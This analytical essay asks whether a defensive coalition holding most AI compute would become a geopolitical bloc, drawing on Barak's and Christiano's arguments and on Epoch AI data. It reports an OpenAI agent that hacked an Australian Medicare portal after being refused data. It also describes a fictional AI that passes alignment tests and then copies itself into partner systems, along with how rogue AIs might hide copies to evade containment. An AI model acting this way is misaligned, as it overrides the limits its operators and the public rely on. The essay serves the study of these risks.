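# Would a Defensive Coalition Holding Most AI Compute Be a Geopolitical Bloc?

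## What does the compute-majority argument claim, and whom does it count as friendly?

The compute-majority defense is a claim in AI safety that the world can contain rogue or misused AI as long as the large majority of computing power runs AI that obeys responsible actors. It assumes that somebody will build dangerous AI and relies on outmatching it, whereas many other proposals aim to stop anyone from building it.

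Compute means the processing power of specialized AI chips. Developers use part of it for training, the long and expensive process that produces an AI model, and part for inference, or running the finished model. Inference compute limits how many copies of a model can run at once and how long each can work on a problem, so it roughly measures how much machine intelligence a chip owner can use. The defense has to cope with rogue AIs, which act against the wishes of everyone entitled to direct them, and with misuse, in which an AI does what its user asks and the user means harm.

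Most AI compute sits in one country, in the hands of a few companies, so relying on a friendly majority means relying on those companies and their government. A geopolitical bloc is a group of states, with their companies, that act together against a rival group because they are politically aligned. Whether the owners of most compute and their allies would form such a bloc depends a good deal on what the argument requires of the majority.

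### Barak's two essays

Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak set out the argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* in January 2025. The essay's last claim is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that does not do what people intend.

Barak uses North Korea to argue that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its relative power, not its absolute power. By the estimate he gives, the country has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and probably chemical and biological weapons too. Two hundred years ago a country with that arsenal might have ruled the world, but today North Korea is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per head. He grants that humanity would be doomed if the only superintelligence aimed to destroy it. If there are many, he argues, the outcome depends on the balance between the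 aligned and unaligned ones.

Barak treats compute as a first approximation to intelligence, which he acknowledges is an oversimplification. People can use compute for attack, defense, or neutral work for profit, as they already do with money and manpower. He argues that the world order holds because spending on policing, defense and other ways of keeping the peace exceeds spending by criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states. AI lets both sides get more from their resources, so in his view the same equilibrium should survive as long as the defenders' share of intelligence dominates the attackers'.

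Barak does not assume that AI helps attackers and defenders equally. The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it, and he claims only that no technology tips this balance infinitely far. His reasoning can be written as an inequality, though he does not write it himself. Let *A* be the attackers' compute, *D* the defenders' compute, and *k* the units of defensive compute needed to offset one unit of attacking compute. Defense holds when *D* > *k* × *A*. Suppose attackers have 1 percent of the world's compute, committed defenders have 9 percent, and owners doing ordinary business have the other 90 percent. Defense then holds for any *k* below 9. If the neutral owners would switch to defense in an emergency, it holds for any *k* below 99. When attackers have this little compute, the result depends most on what the neutral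 owners do.

Barak gives two reasons to think that *k* is moderate. First, he expects the effort an attack takes to grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people in one terror attack is much harder than killing as many in a series of small ones. The curve that relates effort to damage should therefore flatten near the top, so that wiping out humanity completely stays extremely hard even where AI makes lesser attacks easy. Second, he doubts that attackers mainly lack intelligence. Before Pearl Harbor, September 11 and October 7, the defenders had more to gain from better information, and attackers who had calculated the consequences better might often have decided not to attack. These points are only suggestive. Very large terror attacks are rare, which fits Barak's view that they are disproportionately hard, but it would also fit terrorists who gain little from a higher death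 toll. And the three historical attackers were people with causes and countries to lose, which a rogue AI may not have.

In the same essay, Barak rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that civilization at some level of technology faces devastation by default. He argues that if aligned AIs dominate, they will discover a dangerous technology first (his example is SILEX, a cheaper way to enrich uranium for bombs) and leave the world time to prepare. Bostrom assumed that governments have little capacity for prevention, but Barak points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when they mobilized quickly and enforced harsh restrictions. This step of the argument therefore relies on states to do the preparing, and early discovery helps only those who hear about it.

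In June 2025 Barak gave the argument its sharper form in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*. There he assumes that researchers will solve technical alignment, in the sense that they can train AIs to follow the words and the intent of instructions and to report honestly on their own reasoning and actions. He compares this with cryptography, where a longer key makes a successful attack as unlikely as one likes, though real systems still have bugs. Even then some people will run AIs that are not obedient, or that obey bad instructions. Barak believes that the world can handle them on two conditions:

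1. The vast majority of inference compute runs AIs that are "faithful and obedient to responsible actors."
2. People do the work of tilting the offense-defense balance toward the defender.

The work he has in mind is mostly about doing things in the right order. AI can speed up the development of both vaccines and new viruses, and it can verify software as well as break it. If defenders strengthen vaccine production and computer security first, the world will be prepared for later attacks. He wants companies and governments to ask whether each application would be stabilizing or destabilizing if everyone had it, including adversaries, and to postpone the destabilizing ones.

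Barak expects the obedient majority to arise largely by itself, since businesses want tools that do as they are told. That is plausible, but the condition also requires the AI to be in responsible hands, which market demand for obedience doesn't ensure.

Barak sorted compute by what people do with it in his January essay but by whom the AI obeys in his June essay, a change he does not remark on. A data center that prepares tax returns for honest customers is neutral under the January definition but part of the majority under the June one. The June condition could therefore hold even if hardly any compute were used for defense. Elsewhere in the January essay, Barak does also call for developers to always spend a fixed and sufficiently high fraction of compute on safety research, monitoring and mitigation.

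### The strategy-stealing assumption

The idea predates Barak's essays. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources and power that they can later use for whatever they want. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory, where some proofs show that one player could use the other's winning strategy.

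Suppose that people with aligned AI hold 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1 percent. Whatever the unaligned AI does to increase its resources, whether it invests, invents or negotiates, the people can do the same with each 1 percent they hold, so they still hold about 99 percent at the end.

The copying argument assumes more than Barak's does in one respect, because it requires each unit of human-held resources to match a unit held by the AI (a *k* of about 1 in the inequality above). Barak's argument allows a worse ratio if the majority is large enough. The copying argument is also weakest against a surprise attack, which is Barak's greatest concern. An AI that destroyed its rivals would not need to outgrow them. A defender can copy growth step by step, but it cannot copy a surprise attack on an enemy it has not yet found.

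Christiano meant the premise as an assumption for use in other arguments, not as an established claim. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, suggested treating it as a goal to work toward, and Christiano agreed that the goal could use its own name. Dai's more serious objection was that an AI that defers to its user inherits the user's mistakes, and that a person who cannot understand a subtle strategy can hardly steal it. Christiano replied that the user need not understand the strategy. The user can ask the AI to gain flexible influence and keep the user in control of it, and the AI would use everything an unaligned AI knows to judge which resources are useful. Several exchanges later, Dai and another reader were still unsure what "the user's preferences" meant in this answer, and the question remains open.

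Christiano conceded there that he worried people would hand their resources to some unaligned AI that looked like a good idea at the time, and that many others would not be trying to solve alignment at all. This matters for a compute majority because resources counted as human can go unused against unaligned AI, or come under its control, without being taken by force.

### Objections and replies

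One worry is that more and more groups will be able to train highly capable AI in ways that others can hardly monitor or prevent, as the researcher Steven Byrnes assumed in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). AI researchers tend to publish their ideas openly, the tools are getting easier to use, and by Byrnes's count several billion graphics processors, the kind of chip AI runs on, were already scattered around the world. Barak's appeal to relative power is a decent reply, because even a thousand rogue projects could hold just 1 percent of compute between them.

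Byrnes's other main assumption is a bigger problem for the compute-majority argument. He expected AIs of the kind he describes to end up, at least sometimes and perhaps mostly, with goals their makers did not intend, and he thought programmers might see a system misbehave and still not know how to fix it. If so, AIs in the largest data centers would have the same flaw as those in the smallest, and the majority of compute would be friendly only in the sense that its owners are. Barak says at the outset that he is assuming this problem away. He adds that he worries more about partial success than total failure. In partial success, companies find AIs aligned well enough to deploy, but their flaws come to light too late. The compute-majority defense is best read as a claim about what happens after alignment mostly works.

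A different objection concerns a single escaped system. David Scott Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal's AI laboratory Mila and head of the nonprofit Evitable, puts survival ahead of every other kind of resilience in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). Krueger has written that if a rogue AI is already loose, nobody can stop it from improving itself or taking over without tracking down or containing all of its copies. A few hidden machines might be enough to keep it going. Switching off every known AI in response would not help much, because that would also remove the systems best able to fight the rogue one.

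Barak's argument does not require the defenders to find every copy of a hostile AI, only to contain the copies that remain, as North Korea's neighbors contain North Korea. An AI hiding on a handful of computers has very little inference compute, and to become dangerous it must rent, buy or steal more, which gives alert owners a chance to notice. Barak argues in the January essay that detection matters more than prevention, because an attacker who uses a provider's AI must escape notice with every query. But an AI running on its own machines sends no queries to a provider, so the defenders would have to watch the supply of chips and of hacked computers, and tell one another what they see. Barak and Krueger's disagreement depends on how much an AI could do with little compute. If it could improve its own software so much that each chip did the work of thousands, a count of chips would no longer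 measure relative power, and Krueger's argument would be stronger.

The law also restricts defensive AI. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post by the Existential Risk Observatory written partly with the help of AI, points out that people or companies own a defensive AI and are responsible for what it does. It must therefore obey the law, while a rogue AI can break into servers, pay helpers with stolen money and manipulate people. A defender may not enter another owner's machines without consent. Perhaps only an AI working for the police could, and then only against an attacker who is breaking the law, under rules that vary by jurisdiction. No one could lawfully stop a takeover that used only legal means. Looser rules for defensive AI would be hard to pass and carry dangers of their own, and an AI that ignored the rules would provoke a public backlash, which would be greater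 if the AI were more powerful.

The observatory itself counters that a lawful defender can draw on resources a fugitive may lack, such as money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. It also favors several imperfect layers of defense over one perfect one, and illustrates this with a fictional logistics AI called LogiCore-7. The AI passes its alignment tests, then plants copies of itself and gets into the control systems of partner warehouses. Security software and a wider monitoring system each detect part of this activity, a crisis center shared by several organizations combines their findings, and its staff shut the AI down in time. The observatory still concludes that the overall balance is uncertain, because a single weak point, such as access to a sufficiently deadly weapon, can defeat every layer if it is enough for a takeover.

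Of these objections, the legal one does the most to make the argument political. A coalition can hold a majority of compute wherever its chips are, but it needs a government's permission to act, and acting across a border requires permission from at least two governments. Even in the LogiCore-7 story, where everything goes well, the rescue depends on organizations that had already agreed to share alerts.

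### Three meanings of "friendly"

Barak never says who the responsible actors are, and he does not define the "rogue states" he lists among the attackers. Few would dispute that North Korea is one, but governments tend to apply the label to their enemies. His wording gives some hints. He writes of "our adversaries" without naming them. In the June essay's discussion of the danger of governments with perfectly obedient AI, the examples are mostly American: the National Security Agency spying on citizens, a president spying on the opposition, and requests under the Freedom of Information Act. He describes China as an economic competitor, in a rivalry he thinks has also done good, and does not call it rogue. He hopes countries will compete in commerce and science rather than in weapons. It is unclear from the essays whether an ordinary Chinese company's compute would count toward the majority.

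"Responsible" doesn't correspond exactly to any one side, either. Barak fears any government's use of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and regrets that an obedient AI would leave no room for someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. By that standard, an allied government could be irresponsible even when a company in a rival state is harmless.

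Friendly compute, in the broadest sense, is compute whose controllers would use it for defense or let others do so. People can mean at least three things by "friendly," and the argument's conclusion depends on which one they mean.

The weakest sense of "friendly" is *not attacking*. Everyone who runs obedient AI for ordinary purposes qualifies, and since attackers are few, a large majority is easy to reach. Companies and states that are hostile to one another also count, as long as none of them is using AI to attack. Being friendly in this sense does little for the defense beyond denying attackers that compute.

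A stronger meaning of "friendly" is *willing to defend oneself*. An owner that is friendly in this sense spends part of its compute on guarding its own systems, as any competently staffed bank or hospital does. These shares do not simply add up to a common defense, because an attacker with 1 percent of the world's compute can choose a victim with 0.1 percent, and the other 98.9 percent is not used to defend that victim. Self-defense can still protect others. When a company finds and fixes a flaw in software that everybody uses, everybody who installs the fix is safer, including some people the company would not choose to help.

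The strongest reading of "friendly" is *willing to act jointly*: to share warnings and fixes, lend models or compute to a victim, and act against an attacker on behalf of others. Barak's January essay compares totals, which makes most sense on this reading, because an attacker faces the combined total only if the defenders pool their resources. His picture of present-day order is similar, since a burglar faces a police force as well as the householder. But within a country, the government pays for and commands the police. Between countries, someone must decide who receives a warning, whose network gets help first and whom to leave out, and the essays do not specify who.

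The owners of most AI compute could hardly be a bloc if they merely refrain from attacking, because that requires no membership list. If they act jointly, they need a list, and they might become a bloc depending on how they draw it up.

### What would make it a bloc

Joint control of a resource is not enough to make a group of countries a bloc. Iran and Iraq both belonged to OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, throughout their war of 1980 to 1988. The four marks of a bloc below were drawn up for this question and are not a definition that scholars generally use.

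1. *Membership follows political alignment.* States and companies get in because of whose allies they are. A state that behaves well but has the wrong friends stays outside.
2. *The members exclude a named rival.* They shut out a particular state or group of states as such, whatever it does or offers to do with AI.
3. *One state can bind or cut off the rest.* Its laws or orders decide what the other members may use, and it can withdraw access without their consent.
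4. *Companies cannot serve both sides.* A firm that supplies the members has to give up the rival's business, as Western firms had to with many goods during the Cold War, when the United States and its allies kept common lists of what not to sell to the Soviet side.

Each mark of a bloc comes in degrees, and a coalition can have some without the others. It could admit members strictly on their conduct and still depend on a single government's permission. That dependence counts even if the government never uses its power, since members who know they might lose access have to plan for it. Exclusion is a sign of a bloc if the excluded state could get in only by changing sides, rather than by changing what it does with AI. Turning away North Korea for stealing from banks would not be such a sign, because any defense against hackers has to exclude the hackers.

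## Who controls the compute, and are they on one side?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. In its October 2026 collection *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the number and location of AI chips, estimated that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18 percent for the rest of the world.

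The United States alone has a majority of the world's AI compute, so no majority can form without it. China, Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and every other country would have 28 percent if they pooled their chips. Allies' chips also make little difference against a small attacker. Suppose again that attackers have 1 percent of the world's compute and that it takes *k* units of defense to offset one unit of attack. If the United States committed all its compute to defense, it could hold them off for any *k* below 72. Adding every other country except China would raise that limit only to about 90.

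Epoch AI based its estimate on customs records and domestic production data, so the estimate's accuracy depends on what traders declare. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An older Epoch AI dataset listed individual clusters of chips instead of shipments. As of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of these clusters' combined performance and China had 15 percent, while Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had very small shares. The two methods produce US shares within a few percentage points of each other but differ somewhat on China.

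These shares could change, because most of the chips are new. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The world's total AI computing power roughly tripled during 2025. If sales keep up that pace, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 will provide less than 40 percent of the total a year later. The majority could therefore shift within a few years, but only if the new chips went somewhere else, and there is little sign of that. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest supplier of AI computing power in China, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

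### Owners, tenants and the law

A chip's location only partly determines who controls what it does. The local government can send inspectors or cut the power, the owner can refuse a customer, and the customer chooses which AI to run. Each may be subject to the laws of several countries.

Five American hyperscalers, the companies that lead in deploying data centers, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held roughly a quarter of the world total, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, meaning its chips had the processing power of that many Nvidia H100s.

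Epoch AI has no register of chips to consult, so it estimates how many each designer has sold and divides them among the buyers, using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' figures and its own studies of large data centers. This method misses some owners. It also compares chips by their highest rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which may differ from the speed users get. One day after publishing the 71 percent figure, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 5 percent, according to its *Changelog* (2026). If the 71 percent came from the uncorrected total, the corrected share would be nearer 75 percent.

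The hyperscalers' 71 percent is not the same set of chips as the 72 percent located in the United States, because hyperscalers also have data centers abroad and other American companies own chips too. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post based on Epoch AI's data, attributes about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, or 80 percent, to the main cloud providers with headquarters in the United States. If both this and the location figure are right, American companies own at least 8 percent of the world's compute in other countries, which is more than a quarter of all compute outside the United States.

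Many owners rent their chips out, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that its figures track who owns chips, not who uses them. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to models that anyone can download, and to other kinds of AI, such as the recommender systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

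The condition in Barak's June essay concerns whom the AI obeys, so who uses the chips matters more than who owns them. A hyperscaler's data centers run AI for many customers, most of them doing what his January essay would call neutral work. To use those chips for defense in an emergency, someone would have to interrupt paying customers or turn off the systems that sell advertising. A company could do some of this itself, within the limits of its contracts, and a government could order more. The 71 percent is therefore better understood as compute that could become defensive if a few executives, or their government, decided it should.

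Even fewer people may end up deciding how the compute is used. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and their compute has been growing faster than the world's. In an illustration that Epoch AI itself calls naive, the two companies start with 20 percent, grow a third faster than the total, and reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Chip factories and investors might not keep up with such growth. If they did, a defense would depend largely on two companies that own few of the chips they use.

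Several countries can have legal authority over the same chip. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported Nvidia chips for data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that tens of thousands of them seemed to be missing. US export controls cover the chips, Singapore can question the company, and Malaysia can search the data centers. Nobody has proven where the missing chips went. If they reached China, US law is now hard to enforce on them, because selling export-controlled chips is legal there.

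### How much compute China has

By Epoch AI's first count, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. That count left out smuggled chips and the cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock. The range is wide: the group is 90 percent confident that the figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It reached this by blending two estimates:

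- **Chips leaving legal trade.** Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI adjusts this for false or overstated allegations and for cases that nobody caught. Its middle guess is that investigators detect a quarter of diverted compute, though it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. The result is about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the volume each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result is about 700,000.

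The agreement between the two is somewhat reassuring, although both draw on some of the same cases. Megaspeed and employees of the American server maker Supermicro account for about nine-tenths of the compute on the list of alleged diversions, and as of April 2026 most of the allegations had not yet been proven in court.

Smuggling greatly increases China's compute but has little effect on the global balance of compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Adding the central smuggling estimate brings China's total to about 1.9 million, or 9 percent of the world's compute, close to the 10 percent in the location data. At the top of the smuggling range, China's share would be about 14 percent.

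Rented capacity is the bigger unknown. US export controls generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips outside China, subject to limits on their use and checks against sanctions lists. The post on cloud rental puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The higher number, nearly half of the world's compute, is an upper limit rather than a best guess. According to the post, no provider is known to share its figure with the public or the US government.

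Two estimates from the newsletter ChinaTalk suggest that China's compute is far below the ceiling. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that Aqib Zakaria added up chips from every source, including Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and got about 2.8 million, though he admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

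An American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer, either by choice or on Washington's orders, but neither the company nor Washington can easily cut off a data center in Inner Mongolia. Rented chips are therefore the part of China's compute that the United States can most readily take away. They also complicate any simple count of friendly compute, because an American owner may be running AI that obeys a Chinese customer. Anyone who counts compute by nationality has to decide whether to assign those chips to the owner's country or the customer's. If the customer is an ordinary business, Barak's conditions may still hold.

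### What allies add

Even if the United States doesn't need its allies' chips to reach a majority, it needs those allies to make chips, among other things. One Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips inside the world's AI data centers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC depends in turn on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips require. The American majority consists of chips already installed, and the total stock is growing so fast that a country unable to replace its chips and add more would soon see its share shrink.

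The same suppliers affect how much compute China can have. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. It also estimates, from a model of a Taiwan crisis or a break in trade, that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Allies with only a few percent of the world's compute can therefore greatly influence who gets the rest, so chip controls work better as a joint policy than as an American one.

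Allies also have networks that need protecting. An attacker who finds American banks and hospitals well defended can go after those in Canada or Japan, and use hacked computers there to attack the United States. Defenders who monitored only one country's networks would also miss the early signs of an attack that showed up first elsewhere, such as at a power company in a small country.

Jurisdiction also limits defenders, who need local permission to act on machines abroad. American officials can see the gap in the Malaysian trade figures by comparing the two sets of customs records, but only Malaysian officials can open a warehouse in Malaysia. Defenders would face the same limit if a rogue AI rented servers there.

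Allies contribute customs officers and lithography machines, which give them some bargaining power but don't appear in a table of compute shares. They still have to get the AI from someone else, and in an emergency they would depend on the American companies and on whatever Washington allowed those companies to do.

### Independent companies or a national side?

The companies still do business across the political divide. American cloud providers may rent chips to Chinese companies, and in April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to sell its H200 in China. The H200 is more advanced than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In a bloc, companies would have to choose between sides. These companies have had to give up some Chinese business under export controls, but they have kept what the law allows and would probably like more.

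Commerce also shapes their dealings with one another. Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for computing capacity, including all of the Colossus 1 data center. OpenAI, which had long relied on Microsoft, signed deals with Google and Amazon as well. Companies can also organize for defense without a government in the lead. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others published an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. The signatories called for "collective action" to protect critical infrastructure. The letter commits them to little, but it shows that competitors can see a common interest in defense.

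A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in the year is stronger evidence of independence. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by blacklisting the company as a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in court. Barak worries about governments using AI in both of these ways, so by his standard a company might have to defy its government to remain a responsible actor.

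The dispute can also be evidence for the other view. The government was willing to treat an American company as a security threat for setting conditions on its product, and other companies will have noticed. Anthropic is also vulnerable because it rents nearly all its compute from larger companies that value their own government business. It could refuse the Pentagon, but continuing to refuse for years would be harder while its suppliers want to please the government.

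The US government has also intervened in AI companies' research on cryptography. In recent months, OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked both companies to pause this research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

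VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks had gone on since the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He could not establish whether all the companies had paused. He also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compared to "a secret regulatory regime."

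On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Exactly what the agency asked for is therefore unsettled, but the companies have confirmed that they worked closely with the US government on their findings.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when." They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not announce a pause, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and pointing out that there are also labs outside the United States. The companies were cooperating with their government while publicly disagreeing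 with what it had reportedly asked for.

The companies mention only the US government in their statement. Encryption protects banks in Frankfurt as much as banks in New York, and the companies urged everyone to move to newer standards that don't have these weaknesses. But as far as the statement shows, they consulted only Washington about the warning's contents and timing, so foreign governments learned what the companies and Washington had agreed to tell them.

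The White House Accord on Super Intelligence makes the relationship more official. President Trump published it on September 29, 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The voluntary commitments include independent audits and protections against AI entering systems where it should not be, and Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

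On December 3, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and the companies' leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, with standards for internal controls and board reviews to follow in January. The accord remains nonbinding, but the official in charge of the task force, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and his responsibilities include the NSA. After the companies' statement on cryptography, Clayton called their cooperation with the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security."

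The accord would be incomplete as a compute coalition. Of the five hyperscalers, only Google and Meta signed, and together with xAI they own a little under 40 percent of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although they supply much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The White House seems to have chosen companies for the models and chips they make, not for the data centers they own. That makes sense for safety audits, but a plan to mobilize compute in an emergency would need Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to take part.

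On balance, the companies look like businesses with their own interests that have grown used to consulting the US government. They can argue with it, and Anthropic has taken it to court. But no other state has comparable influence over them, and the US order that cut foreigners off in June 2026 showed how far that influence can go. The companies could therefore end up on the US side without feeling any loyalty to it.

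### The breach in Australia

Australia is one of the closest allies of the United States, so its experience in 2026 is a reasonable test of how friendly company-run AI is to allies. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent, an AI that carries out a task by itself, was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

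The Australian government heard nothing about the OpenAI Medicare breach for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare 29 days later, on September 10, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard only after nine days, so Australia was responsible for part of the delay.

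The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The incident is still awkward for the compute-majority argument, because nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Australia and the agent was running on compute that an Australian would have counted as friendly by location, owner and government. For a short time the AI was rogue in the plain sense that nobody entitled to direct it had wanted a break-in. Barak's first condition is that AI be faithful and obedient, which an alliance between governments cannot ensure.

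The slow warning is a separate problem. Members of a joint defense need to tell one another quickly what has gone wrong, and OpenAI sent its email four weeks after recording the breach. By its own account, it reported its cryptographic findings to Washington "promptly." The comparison is not entirely fair, because weaknesses in the world's encryption matter far more than a flaw in one statistics portal. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how prompt they were. Still, OpenAI consulted closely with officials in Washington but had to use a public inbox to warn an ally.

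After OpenAI breached an Australian health department website, Australia turned to its own police powers and parliament for protection against the American company's AI. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. He told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). An inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The government also intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

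## Who was let in when AI cyber defense was first organized as a coalition?

The first real attempt at a defensive coalition around AI began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The company gave selected organizations access to a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally capable tool. Researchers call this structured access, meaning that only vetted users may work with a powerful model, and only under conditions. The plan gives defenders access first, as Barak recommends.

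Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it would not simply release its model Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed these flaws by the time of the announcement. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely.

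### The first fifty partners

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All are based in the United States. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

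The initial group of about 50 were mostly American companies, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Oracle was among them, so at least four of the five hyperscalers took part. For some time the only known member from outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It found that Mythos could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get in until June, although the flaws were in software that Europeans use as much as Americans do.

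Being American did not guarantee admission either. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the consortium left out OpenAI, Anthropic's fiercest rival, which was reportedly about six months behind in building a comparable model. Commercial rivalry is the obvious explanation, though Anthropic may also have thought that a company with strong models of its own needed less help.

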